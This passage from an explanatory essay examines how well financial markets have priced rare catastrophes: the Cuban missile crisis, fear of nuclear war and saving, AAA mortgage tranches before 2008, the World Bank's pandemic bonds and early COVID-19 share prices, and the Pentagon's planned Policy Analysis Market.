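Both prices have fallen by 19%, though, because investors now prefer money they can spend before the disaster to any payment after it. The return on the bond has risen from 6% to 32%, so interest rates can reflect a fear of extinction even if relative prices can't. No such rise happened in 1962. Finer reports that the yield on four-week Treasury bills, which are very short-term loans to the US government, fell by about 0.005 percentage points the day after Kennedy's speech. The cancellation may therefore explain why shares held up against bonds, but not why neither became much cheaper in dollars. Tabarrok's cake may be part of the answer, since interest rates jump only if people badly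 want to spend more straight away, and there is a limit to what anyone wants to buy in a week. A simpler answer is that few investors feared extinction.

### A war that people expected to survive

The result depends on everybody dying. In another version of the example, the disaster is a war that leaves survivors so poor that a dollar is worth $3 to them in today's terms. If the war happens, the share pays $20 and the bond pays $60. As the chance of war rises from 1% to 20%, the share falls from $91.68 to $85.60, while the bond rises from $95.85 to $112. The ratio of share price to bond price drops from 0.96 to 0.76, which would be easy to notice. Andrews and Farboodi likewise distinguish extinction from disasters in which assets keep paying, and note that fear of the latter can raise the value of safe assets.

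In a 1963 survey that Finer cites, a majority of Americans said the United States could recover from a nuclear war, although most put their own chances of survival at no better than even. During the crisis, Kennedy spoke of 200 million dead and Khrushchev of 500 million, about a sixth of the world's population. Scientists didn't warn of a nuclear winter until the 1980s. Investors could therefore imagine a war that destroyed cities but left some companies paying dividends, and relative share prices could have reflected their fears.

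Finer finds that shares in companies based in likely target cities fell slightly more than others during the crisis. The biggest cities were the likely Soviet targets, according to both declassified war games and opinion polls. Among 601 listed companies, shares in those with headquarters in the ten most populous urban areas fell 0.73 percentage points more than the rest on 23 October, after allowing for industry and other influences on returns. The gap was 0.99 points among larger companies, and it shrank as the crisis eased. Shuffling the companies' locations at random 1,000 times rarely produced a gap that big.

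This is good evidence that investors were thinking about which companies a war would destroy, and it counts against Ferguson's view that they had given up on calculation. It is not conclusive, because a company's factories may be far from its head office, and Finer's charts show that big-city companies tended to do worse whenever the market fell. Also, ten companies based in states with many missile silos and bomber bases, which the war games also marked as targets, showed no extra fall.

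Shares in industries connected with war production did best that day, and shares in industries that relied on discretionary consumer spending did worst. So part of the fall reflected the prospect of a long, expensive stand-off rather than a nuclear exchange.

Finer also asks whether the overall fall was big enough. Finer uses surveys about the likelihood of a world war, and the seven crises between 1953 and 1965 that involved at least a veiled nuclear threat, to estimate that Americans gave a typical crisis about a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war. Official planners thought output per worker might recover to half its pre-war level within a year. The expected loss is then about 4.5% of a share's value, before counting that a dollar would be worth more to impoverished survivors. Investors had presumably allowed for some of this before the speech. Even so, Finer's full model matches a fall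 of 2.6% only if they minded risk less than economists usually assume.

Investors may have underreacted, or they may have been more optimistic than the people answering surveys. Finer suggests that a fund manager had little to gain from protecting clients against a nuclear war, and would look bad if no war came. Investors have also been slow to react to survivable disasters. Burdekin and Siklos cite research on France and Poland, where share indices fell less than 25% from their peaks as the countries faced German conquest.

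### Whether fear of war reduced saving

Someone who expects to die in a war has little reason to save, and can save less without finding anybody to bet against. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) hypothesized that a greater nuclear threat shortens people's horizons, so they spend more and invest less. Slemrod tested this by adding measures of the threat to a standard statistical model of American saving. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe.

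A companion study, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984. A 10 percent increase (presumably percentage points) in the share of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 points lower. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less, even after controlling for demographic, economic and psychological differences.

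The size of the cross-country effect is hard to believe. Russett and Slemrod report that the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years fell from 52% in 1983 to 29% in 1989. If the cross-country estimate held over time, that drop should have raised saving by about 9% of income. The American personal saving rate fell instead. The two polls asked different questions and much else changed in the 1980s, but countries also differ in many ways besides their fear of war. With only twenty countries, one or two unusual ones could produce a strong correlation. The survey of individuals is better evidence, though a gloomy or impatient temperament could make a person both expect war and save little.

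The missile crisis seems to have changed behaviour in at least one way. Burdekin and Siklos cite a study which found that births rose nine months later in states closer to Cuba, by nearly 0.2 children per thousand women in Florida. That fits the idea that people care less about the future when they may not live to see it, but the effect is tiny.

### Calm prices in a world that survived

Every price record we have comes from a world that survived, so we could never observe a market that wrongly stayed calm just before human extinction. The absence of war in 1962 therefore doesn't show that the calm investors were right.

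In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the chance of catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, that would have left no observers. Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that long survival is evidence that the danger was low, even if people couldn't have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She would take a long history without a fatal eruption as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that an Earthling with the same records should think so too, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have.

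Thomas seems to be right, and the earlier estimate of natural extinction risk from humanity's long survival depends on this. But one crisis provides very little evidence. Peace was 99% likely if the chance of war in 1962 was 1%, and 67% likely if it was one in three, so the outcome favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.5. Finer's seven crises together provide more evidence. If the chance of nuclear war was one in three each time, the world had only a 6% chance of getting through them all. If it was 9% each time, the world had a 52% chance, and if it was 1%, a 93% chance.

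Survival is therefore some evidence that the average crisis carried less than a one-in-three risk of nuclear war, but not that investors knew this. If share prices had been completely unable to reflect the risk of nuclear war, they would also have stayed steady, and the world would have survived just as often. Testing whether markets can register such risks requires disasters that did happen but were small enough to leave investors alive and price records intact.

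## Mortgage securities before the crash of 2008

The crash of the American mortgage market brought down some of the country's largest banks, but investors lived through it, the exchanges stayed open, and people who had bet against mortgages collected their winnings. If markets can price rare catastrophes well, they should have priced this one well.

Securities that Wall Street made by repackaging loans were at the centre of the crash. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, report that about 60% of such securities worldwide had an AAA rating, the highest grade that credit rating agencies give, compared with less than 1% of company bonds. By 2008 the agencies had cut many of those ratings to junk, including 27 of the 30 they had given to Merrill Lynch's mortgage-related securities in 2007.

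### Making safe bonds out of risky loans

A bank puts loans into a pool and sells claims on the repayments. These claims, called tranches, absorb losses in a fixed order. In a pool of two $1 loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing, the junior tranche loses its dollar if either loan defaults, and the senior tranche loses its dollar only if both do. If the defaults are unrelated, the senior tranche has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of losing its dollar, so the bank has made a fairly safe asset out of two risky loans.

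How safe it really is depends on the default correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the defaults are unrelated and 1 when the loans always default together. If each loan defaults with probability p, then

chance that both default = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Default correlation (ρ) | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

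The two failure rates always add up to 20%, because slicing the pool doesn't remove any losses. A higher correlation moves losses from the junior tranche to the senior one. Someone who assumes a correlation of 0 when it is 0.5 gets the average loss right but underestimates the senior tranche's risk by a factor of more than five.

In a large mortgage pool, losses on the senior tranche depend almost entirely on the state of the economy. Suppose that 5% of several thousand mortgages default in ordinary times and 40% default in a housing slump, and that the senior tranche starts to lose money once 20% have defaulted. Individual borrowers' bad luck averages out, so the tranche is nearly certain to pay in full in ordinary times and nearly certain to take losses in a slump.

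Banks also pooled the riskier tranches of many such securities and sliced them again, which made the ratings of the new securities fragile. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. The middle tranches of these pools were rated just above junk, but pooling and re-slicing them produced a new middle tranche rated AAA. If the true chance of default was 10% instead of 5%, this AAA tranche lost half its expected payoff. They also assumed that defaults in one pool were independent of defaults in another. Real mortgage pools often held loans from the same regions and years, so the real securities were probably even more fragile.

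Subprime lending, or lending to people with poor credit, grew from about $97 billion in 1996 to $600 billion in 2006. Lenders often required little or no proof of income. One index of 20 medium-grade subprime securities traded as high as 98 cents on the dollar in 2007 but was worth about 5 cents by August 2008.

### A rating leaves out when a bond fails

A credit rating measures how likely a bond is to fail, and sometimes how much its holders would lose, but not what else would be going wrong at the time. According to the rating agency Fitch's historical figures, an AAA bond has about a 0.2% chance of defaulting within ten years. Suppose a company bond fails this often through the company's own bad luck, and a senior tranche fails just as often but only in a slump, when a dollar is worth three times as much as usual. Leaving interest aside, insuring $100 of the company bond should cost about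 20 cents, and insuring $100 of the tranche about 60 cents. The tranche's risk-neutral probability of failure is three times higher, which an investor who relies on the rating would miss.

In an earlier paper, *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) tested whether investors were missing it. They studied tranches of an index of default insurance on 125 American companies with good credit. The test concerned company debt, but they argue that the same logic applies to mortgages.

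They combined the prices of five-year options on the S&P 500 to work out what investors would pay today for a dollar that arrives only if the stock market ends up at a particular level. They then modelled how many of the 125 companies would default at each level, and adjusted the model until it matched the market price of insuring against defaults across all 125. The model gave each tranche's payoff at every level of the stock market, and the option prices gave the value of those payoffs.

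Coval and colleagues found that between September 2004 and September 2007, a buyer of an AAA tranche could have earned four to five times as much extra yield by taking similar risks in the options market. The possibility of extreme crashes explains little of this shortfall, because most tranches still looked too expensive when the researchers assumed that the stock market could not fall by more than 60% in five years. The most junior tranche, known as "toxic waste", looked too cheap.

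Their explanation is that investors chose securities by credit rating. The tranches traded at about the same yields as corporate bonds with the same rating, and many pension funds and insurers could hold only highly rated securities under their own rules. For any given rating, the cheapest security to supply is one that fails only in the worst states of the economy, and the senior tranches of large pools come close to this.

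### The dispute over the shortfall

Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2012) redid the comparison in *On the Relative Pricing of Long Maturity Index Options* and found hardly any shortfall before the crisis. Their main change was to match the price of insuring the companies against default for one to four years, as well as for five. Strong companies rarely slide gradually into default within a year, so the price of one-year insurance suggests that investors feared sudden collapses at single companies. If more of the default risk comes from single companies, less comes from a general slump, which makes the senior tranches safer.

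The assumption about sudden collapses accounts for most of the disagreement. For the tranche that absorbs losses between 7% and 10% of the index, the market price of insurance was 0.28% a year. Coval and colleagues' method gives a fair price of 1.50%, and Collin-Dufresne and colleagues' gives 0.26%. When Collin-Dufresne and colleagues removed the sudden collapses from their model, the price rose to 1.33%. But without the collapses, the model's price for one-year insurance on the whole index was 0.01%, compared with a market price of 0.14%, so there was good reason to include them. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues also find it puzzling that the hedge funds and banks active in both markets would have ignored such a large discrepancy.

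Seo and Wachter (2016), in *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?*, likewise find that prices in the two markets were consistent. In their model the chance of an economic disaster varies over time, and they infer it from option prices. It was close to zero before the crisis and about 4% a year in September 2008. With these estimates, the model also explains the prices of senior tranches in both periods.

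Collin-Dufresne and colleagues probably have the stronger argument, but prices can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Options traders may have overlooked the same danger. However, very few of the companies in the index ever defaulted, and the insurance on its senior tranches never paid out, so the low price of that insurance may have been justified.

Thousands of AAA mortgage securities failed, but the same nationwide fall in house prices caused all the failures, so they are closer to one surprise than to thousands. Stronger evidence against the market is that some of the people grading the securities had barely considered such a fall. In March 2007 an analyst from an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, questioned Fitch about its model on a conference call. According to First Pacific's chief executive, Fitch replied that the model assumed house prices would keep rising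 by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. Fitch reportedly added that the model would break down completely if prices fell by even 1% or 2% a year for an extended period, and that the damage might reach the AAA tranches.

### When everybody forgets the same risk

*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) models markets in which people do not consider an unlikely outcome at all. A pool of loans might pay $120 if the economy grows, $90 in a downturn and $50 in a recession, the least likely of the three. Investors want perfectly safe bonds, and banks want to sell as many of these as they can. If people remember that a recession is possible, the banks can promise only $50. If everyone forgets, the banks promise $90 and sincerely believe the bonds are safe.

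Then some mildly bad news reminds people of recessions. In a recession, only $50 would be available to pay the $90 promised, or 56 cents on the dollar. Investors who insist on safety now value the bonds at 56 cents and rush to sell them. If the chance of recession is still only 5%, the bonds are worth about 98 cents on average, and the banks, which in the model care only about the average, would buy them for less. But the banks have far less money than the investors and can't afford to buy all the bonds, so the price may fall far below 98 cents.

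The model explains why banks issued so many structured securities before the crash and why modest news could do so much damage. American issuance rose from $25–40 billion a quarter in 2005 to about $100 billion around the start of 2007, then fell to less than $5 billion in 2008. Gennaioli and colleagues see the same pattern in the early 1990s. Banks had designed mortgage securities to withstand early repayment, but interest rates fell and homeowners refinanced in record numbers. All their examples ended badly, however, so these cases don't show how often investors forget about a risk that never materializes.

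At least one person who earned a living from the boom saw the danger. In December 2006 a manager at a rating agency wrote to a colleague that the agencies were creating a monster, and hoped that they would all be "wealthy and retired" before the "house of cards" fell.

### Why the sceptics didn't correct the price

Bank executives also had little reason to stop. In July 2007 Chuck Prince, then head of Citigroup, predicted that things would get complicated when the easy money ran out, but said the bank was "still dancing". A bank that left the business early would have given up large fees while its rivals kept collecting them.

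Outsiders had more to gain from acting on their doubts. The hedge fund manager Michael Burry began buying default insurance on subprime securities in 2005, and John Paulson's firm made about $15 billion in 2007 from similar bets. But before Burry's bet paid off, he had to stop his clients from withdrawing their money.

Even a good bet against mortgage securities is hard to hold. Suppose a fund with $20 million buys insurance on $100 million of these securities for 2% a year. The insurance will pay $50 million if the market crashes, and the manager correctly puts the chance of that at 10% a year. The fund therefore spends $2 million a year for an average return of $5 million. But there is a 73% chance of no crash in the first three years, which would leave the fund down 30%. Its clients can't tell whether the manager is early or wrong, and if some of them leave, the fund may have to give up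 some of its insurance. If optimism spreads and insurance gets cheaper, the fund may also have to post more collateral, even though the lower price makes the bet look better.

Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. Arbitrage here means trades that exploit a mistaken price and help to correct it. Shleifer and Vishny described the problem of impatient clients in 1997.

Sceptics also needed a way to bet against housing. A person who thought houses were overpriced couldn't easily borrow one and sell it, and traders had no subprime index to bet against until January 2006, when much of the bad lending had already happened.

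### Insurance against a crash that the government may stop

The price of insurance can understate a danger that investors see clearly, because they expect a rescue. Suppose that shares in two banks cost $100 each, and that there is a 5% chance of a crash that would cut the price of each to $20. An investor can insure the shares with put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price. Two separate puts at $80 each would pay a total of $120 after the crash, and so would a single put on the pair at $160. Ignoring the extra value of a dollar in a crisis, both kinds of insurance should cost $6.

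If investors now expect the government to save one of the banks and keep its shares at $100, the separate puts would pay $60 and should cost $3. The joint put would pay only $40, since the surviving bank's shares offset part of the loss, and should cost $2. Both kinds of insurance have become much cheaper, and the joint put has fallen the most, although a crisis is as likely as before.

In *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016) found this pattern in options on American financial shares. In March 2009, insuring the companies individually cost 69% more than insuring the sector as a whole, a gap of 12.4 cents per dollar insured. Between 2003 and 2007, before the crisis, the gap never exceeded 3.3 cents.

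The price gap between the two kinds of insurance widened, although by the usual logic it should have narrowed. Financial shares were moving together much more closely than before, and if all shares fall together, both kinds of insurance pay out at the same time. Greater fear should also have narrowed the gap, because frightened investors pay extra mainly for protection against general crashes. The gap widened by an average of 31% in the five days after government announcements that made a bailout more likely, and shrank by 38% after announcements that made one less likely. No comparable gap opened when technology shares crashed between 2000 and 2002.

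Kelly and colleagues estimate that the expected rescue cut the price of insuring the sector by 73% on average during the crisis. The estimate depends on their model, and they call it an approximation. If it is right, the insurance would have cost nearly four times as much without the guarantee. The price might even fall as the danger grew, if a worse crisis made a rescue more likely. Options traders were right to accept a lower price, because shareholders stood to lose less. Taxpayers would bear much of the rest, and the price didn't include their losses. The price of insuring AI companies might also leave out taxpayers' losses if investors came to expect a government backstop.

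The gap was small before the crisis, so it is weak evidence that hopes of a bailout explain the high price of mortgage securities in 2006.

### Regulators and the AAA grade

Regulators had mostly made the same mistake as investors, and their rules helped to spread it. The international Basel rules required banks to hold capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) against their securities, but only half as much for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. This gave banks a strong reason to buy anything with an AAA grade and a slightly higher yield. In 2005 a committee of central bankers considered whether rating agencies might be too generous because issuers paid them. It concluded that the problem was probably no worse than with ordinary bonds, and that concern for their reputations would keep the agencies honest.

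A planner who relied on the ratings would have made the same mistake as the market. Hayek's argument concerns people who act on their own local knowledge, and by 2006 much of the mortgage market no longer worked that way. The loan officers who approved mortgages without checking incomes knew how poor the loans were, but the loans were repackaged several times before they reached the final buyers, who often looked only at the rating. Because so many buyers relied on the same few models, their errors didn't cancel out. The capital rules encouraged this reliance, though many investors would probably have chosen it anyway, since checking thousands of mortgages is expensive.

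Prices fell before officials acted. An index of subprime mortgage securities with the lowest investment-grade rating had lost more than a quarter of its value by the end of February 2007. A month later Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the damage from subprime lending seemed likely to be contained, and the Fed took no emergency measures until August. Banks did not respond to the index either, and issued about $100 billion of new structured securities in each of the first two quarters of that year.

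## Pandemic bonds and share prices at the start of COVID-19

Mortgage investors were judging a danger that their own lending had helped create, whereas a pandemic starts outside the financial system. When COVID-19 appeared at the end of 2019, some investors already held a security that would lose them money if a pandemic broke out.

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds so that cash would be ready early in an outbreak, because help had come too late in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. These were catastrophe bonds, which pay higher interest but whose holders lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The Bank held the investors' money, and donor governments paid for the extra interest. If an outbreak met the conditions in the prospectus, the money would go to the poorest countries. Otherwise the investors would get it back in July 2020. Reinsurers,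 which insure insurance companies, took on another $105 million of the same risk through contracts called swaps.

### From an interest rate to a probability

The World Bank (2017) published the bonds' terms, and the trade publication Artemis lists their modelled risks in its directory entry *IBRD CAR 111-112*. LIBOR was then the standard rate at which banks lent to one another.

| | Class A | Class B |
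|---|---|---|
| Amount sold | $225 million | $95 million |
| Diseases covered | Flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and similar viruses, three other fevers |
| Yearly interest above LIBOR | 6.50% | 11.10% |
| Modelled chance of a loss each year | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modelled average loss each year | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Chance of a loss implied by the interest | 9.0% | 13.5% |

The last row is the yearly chance of a loss implied by the bond's extra interest. In the model, a Class B holder who loses anything loses 82% of the money on average (7.74 ÷ 9.44). If the yearly chance of a loss is p, someone with $100 in the bond should expect to lose $82 × p a year. An investor who cares only about averages would want that much in extra interest. The bond pays $11.10, so p = 11.10 ÷ 82, or 13.5%.

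This is a risk-neutral probability, so it includes extra pay for losses that might come in a general slump. Investors may also have distrusted the model, and the interest rate alone isn't enough to separate the two reasons. Fear of a slump is probably not the whole explanation, since storm bonds also pay more than their modelled losses. The World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond* describes a storm bond that pays investors 6.75% a year for a modelled loss of 2.48%, or 2.7 times the expected loss, compared with 1.8 times for Class A and 1.4 times for Class B.

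The interest rate probably reflected little dispersed knowledge about viruses. A single firm, AIR Worldwide, did all the modelling, and many buyers relied on it, as many buyers of mortgage securities had relied on ratings. A fund manager who bought some of the bonds told Bloomberg that investors in this market were used to property claims and had never looked at how the World Health Organization (WHO) responds to outbreaks. Demand for the bonds was so strong that the Bank cut the interest it had first proposed by nearly a tenth, but this seems to have been because investors wanted high yields.

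The outcome doesn't show whether the model or the market was closer, because a 9.44% yearly chance of a loss means a 26% chance of at least one loss in three years, and a 13.5% yearly chance means 35%. The bond's price also gave no information about the risk of extreme pandemics, because Class B holders could lose all their money while most of the deaths were still to come.

### A payout after 107 days

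For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially, by AIR's calculation.

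China told the WHO about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ended on 24 March. In its first report, in early April, AIR found that the outbreak was growing too slowly to meet the growth condition. Artemis suspected that the decline of the epidemic in China had lowered the growth rate. In its second report, dated 16 April, AIR found that the outbreak had met the condition on 31 March. Class B holders lost everything, and Class A holders lost 16.67%, the maximum for a coronavirus. Including the swaps, the payout was $195.84 million, which the Bank divided among 64 countries.

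Critics thought this was much too slow. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cites WHO estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million one month after that. The bonds had also paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo that killed almost 2,300 people, because too few people died in neighbouring Uganda. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argues that the payout conditions had to be complicated and slow to be met, or investors would have lost money too often to be interested. In *Pandemic bonds*, Jonas (2019) recommends spending on ordinary health systems instead, which returns 25–88% a year according to the Bank's analyses.

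The World Bank argues that the money arrived early for the countries it was meant for, which had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the bonds triggered. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, replies that those cases were already spread over 59 countries, so other measures would have revealed the crisis much sooner. But Meenan also thinks waiting had a purpose, because early case counts are erratic. Donors came out ahead financially, paying $107.2 million in premiums for a payout of nearly twice as much.

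They were lucky, though, because by AIR's figures the expected payout over three years was only about $64 million, or 60 cents for each dollar of premium. That can be a sensible price for protection against ruin, but the World Bank could easily have borrowed the whole sum. The former US Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers compared the scheme to "me insuring my toaster", according to an email quoted in Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). The critics seem to be right about the cost. The delay did less harm than they suggest, because the Bank could spend its own money first and treat the payout as a refund, and it had promised the poorest countries funds before the bonds triggered.

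The contract was also at fault for the late payout, which investors anticipated. Artemis reports that bids for Class B bonds averaged 45–55 cents on the dollar in the last week of February and were as low as 5 cents by 2 March, more than six weeks before the payout. Bids for Class A fell to 75–80 cents. This is odd, because holders could lose at most 16.67 cents to a coronavirus, and the bonds had only months left in which a flu pandemic could cause a larger loss. Perhaps some bidders hadn't fully understood the 386-page prospectus, or were hoping to find someone who needed to sell quickly.

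The World Bank did not renew the bonds and closed the facility in April 2021. Catastrophe bonds had appealed to investors because hurricanes and earthquakes rarely coincide with stock market crashes, but COVID-19 caused losses on the pandemic bonds and the rest of their portfolios at the same time. The same fund manager said his firm would probably have bought a new series if it excluded COVID-19. Investors might also resist catastrophe bonds for AI. Storm bonds have done better. Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2026* records that Jamaica's earlier bond paid out in full after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. In 2026 the World Bank sold a $200 million successor to 25 investors, up from 15 in 2024. Its trigger depends on a storm's central air pressure, which is much easier to measure than the growth of an epidemic.

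### Exposed companies fell first

Share prices had no trigger to wait for, so they are a better test of when investors noticed the danger.

| Date in 2020 | Health news | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| 2–17 January | US, European and WHO experts issue their first notices | American companies that trade with China slip slightly |
| 20–30 January | China confirms spread between people and locks down Wuhan; WHO declares an international emergency | These companies fall further behind, and several Asian indices drop |
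| 19 February | China has more than 2,000 deaths | The S&P 500 closes at a record |
| 24–28 February | Northern Italy is under lockdown | Shares plunge in America and Europe |
| 11–16 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | Expected volatility passes its 2008 peak |
| 23 March | The US central bank announces support for company borrowing | The S&P 500 is 34% below its record |
| 16 April | Deaths approach 150,000 | AIR reports that the pandemic bonds have triggered |

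*Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020) measured American companies' exposure to China by how often their annual reports mentioned trade with it, then compared share returns within each industry after adjusting for movements in the whole market. Between 21 January and 21 February, shares in companies with one standard deviation more exposure did 1.7% worse. Investors were therefore marking down exposed companies about five weeks before the broad sell-off.

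A smaller gap, of roughly 0.4%, appeared between 2 and 17 January. Ramelli and Wagner think sophisticated investors may have been acting on news from Wuhan. They point out that exposed companies should have been doing well, since the United States and China signed a trade deal on 15 January. But investors had known since December that the deal was coming, and shares often slip once good news is already in the price. United Airlines was the first American company to mention the virus on a conference call, on 22 January. The January gap could easily have another cause.

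Once the virus reached Italy, exposure to China stopped mattering to share prices. Investors now worried about which companies would run out of money, and shares in those with large debts and little cash fell furthest. Shares in heavily indebted companies fell even if the companies had hardly any foreign business.

### The record high of 19 February

The S&P 500 reached its record 50 days after China's report to the WHO, 30 days after China confirmed that people were infecting one another, and 20 days after the WHO declared an emergency. The VIX, an index of how much volatility options traders expect, was around 14, below its historical average of 20, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Market Underappreciated the Risk of a Pandemic*. If investors had seen a 10% chance of a 34% crash, the S&P 500 should have been about 3.4% lower than without the virus. Nobody knows where the index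 would have been without the virus, but a record high suggests investors thought the chance of such a crash was much smaller than 10%.

Investors had some reason to be calm. Jackwerth (2020) finds in *What Do Index Options Teach Us About COVID-19?* that the S&P 500 had not reacted to SARS or to the H1N1 flu. Investors behaved as if the new virus were another SARS, worrying about companies that depended on China and ignoring the rest.

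Fear of a crash should be easiest to see in put option prices. Jackwerth analysed S&P 500 options much as Coval and colleagues had, and found no noticeable worry about the pandemic on 20 February. Concern appeared by 28 February but did not reach full force until 16 March. *Covid-19 and market expectations* (Hanke, Kosolapova and Weissensteiner, 2020) compared options in several countries and described the first reaction as "late, abrupt and simultaneous", which suggests that traders in different countries were making the same mistake.

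Breugem, Corvino and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Pandemic tail risk*. They sorted nine sectors of the American market by how easily employees could work from home, and measured how much extra investors paid for insurance against very large falls. In the three sectors least suited to home working, this measure began rising at the start of February, more than two weeks before the record high. For the S&P 500 as a whole, it rose only from 0.157 to 0.167 before shares fell, and jumped to 0.54 afterwards.

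Breugem and colleagues report that those three sectors went on to fall about as much as the whole market, while the middle group fell more. One of the three was consumer staples, and Ramelli and Wagner found that food and staples retailers were among the strongest performers during the crash. Some options traders were evidently nervous in early February, but it's doubtful that they knew which sectors were most at risk.

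Traders were slow to react even after the crash began. VIX futures let people bet on how volatile the stock market will be in the coming months. *Volatility Markets Underreacted to the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* finds that in late February and early March these futures cost less than simple statistical forecasts implied. Anyone who followed the forecasts and bought would have made money, which is hard to reconcile with the efficient market hypothesis.

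### Health agencies and forecasters

The WHO declared an emergency, its highest formal alarm, 25 days before the market plunged on 24 February. The plunge came 16 days before the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, but the earlier declaration mattered more because it addressed the main question of whether the outbreak was a serious international danger.

Professional forecasters did no better than investors. A World Economic Forum report on global risks, published on 15 January, ranked infectious disease tenth by impact and rated it quite unlikely. On 20 February, "superforecasters" at the company Good Judgment, chosen for their excellent records, gave only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases within a month, but the worldwide count passed that number within the month.

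In early January, doctors in Wuhan knew the most about the new virus. One of them, an eye doctor named Li Wenliang, had warned former classmates in a private chat group that a SARS-like virus was spreading. This was what Hayek called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. But a doctor in Wuhan was very unlikely to use it to short American airlines, and by 7 January China was suppressing online discussion of the virus, so traders had to wait for the news like everybody else.

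Share prices fell quickly after the news from Italy. The S&P 500 lost a third of its value in 33 days, and people who had bought protection in February could collect in March. Jackwerth finds that financial firms bought protection in the four weeks before 16 March, while ordinary customers bought it a month later, when the market was already recovering. So a market can follow a disaster that unfolds over weeks when traders who judge it correctly can profit within months, though it gave little advance warning of this one.

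### How much of the crash was fear

The size of the fall is a poor guide to what investors expected to happen. Ramelli and Wagner cite work by Niels Gormsen and Ralph Koijen on dividend futures, which are contracts on the dividends companies will pay in a particular year. These contracts help researchers separate expected dividends from the return investors demand for taking risks. Gormsen and Koijen concluded that shares fell far more than the worsening growth outlook could explain, because investors had begun to demand a much higher return.

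Anyone who read the option prices in Jackwerth's study as plain forecasts would also have thought investors far more pessimistic than they were. Unadjusted prices on 16 March implied a 42% chance of a crash scenario, with the S&P 500 around 1,505 in December, and a 58% chance of a normal one, with the index near 2,966. After Jackwerth adjusted for investors' dislike of risk, the centres of the two scenarios were only about 300 points apart, instead of 1,461.

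By 26 May the S&P 500 had recovered to 2,992, about 12% below its record, while known deaths had risen from 7,180 in mid-March to 351,979. Share prices followed expected company profits, which governments and central banks had done a great deal to protect.

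## Event contracts on terrorist attacks and nuclear detonations

A prediction market lets people trade on a disaster itself, whereas company profits depend only loosely on how many people a virus will kill. American regulators call the market's contracts event contracts. They are like the disaster contract described earlier, and usually pay $1 if a stated event happens.

### The Pentagon's market in Middle Eastern politics

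The US Defense Department nearly opened a prediction market on war and terrorism in 2003. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, helped design it. His *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* recounts that DARPA, the department's agency for speculative research, had been funding work on the idea since 2001. In a paper written before the planned launch, Polk, Hanson and colleagues expected live trading to start in September 2003.

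The Policy Analysis Market was to cover eight countries, with contracts on such things as political instability, military activity and economic growth. Its designers also wanted people to trade on combinations of events, because a government considering a troop withdrawal wants to know what will happen if it goes ahead. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the troops leave costs 20 cents, and one that pays $1 if they leave and the local government falls costs 6 cents. Traders then put the chance that the local government falls after a withdrawal at 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. If a contract that pays $1 if the local government falls, whether or not the troops leave, costs 14 cents, traders put the chance that it falls if the troops stay at (14 − 6) ÷ (100 − 20), or 10%. The withdrawal may not cause the difference, because troops may leave when the local government is already in trouble.

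Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and most would never attract both a buyer and a seller. Hanson published a solution in 2003, an automated dealer that always quotes a price for every combination. If the dealer has sold q contracts on a combination, then

price of the combination = e^(q/b) ÷ (sum of e^(q/b) over all combinations)

The sponsor chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move a price. Buying one combination raises its price and lowers the others, so the prices always add up to $1. If all n combinations start at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln(n). Thirty yes-or-no questions produce about a billion combinations, but with b = $100 the sponsor can lose at most $2,079.

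The dealer pays much less for knowledge of tail risks than for knowledge of more likely events. With b = $100, a trader earns an average of $36.81 for correctly raising a price from 50% to 90%, but $4.13 for correctly raising it from 1% to 5%.

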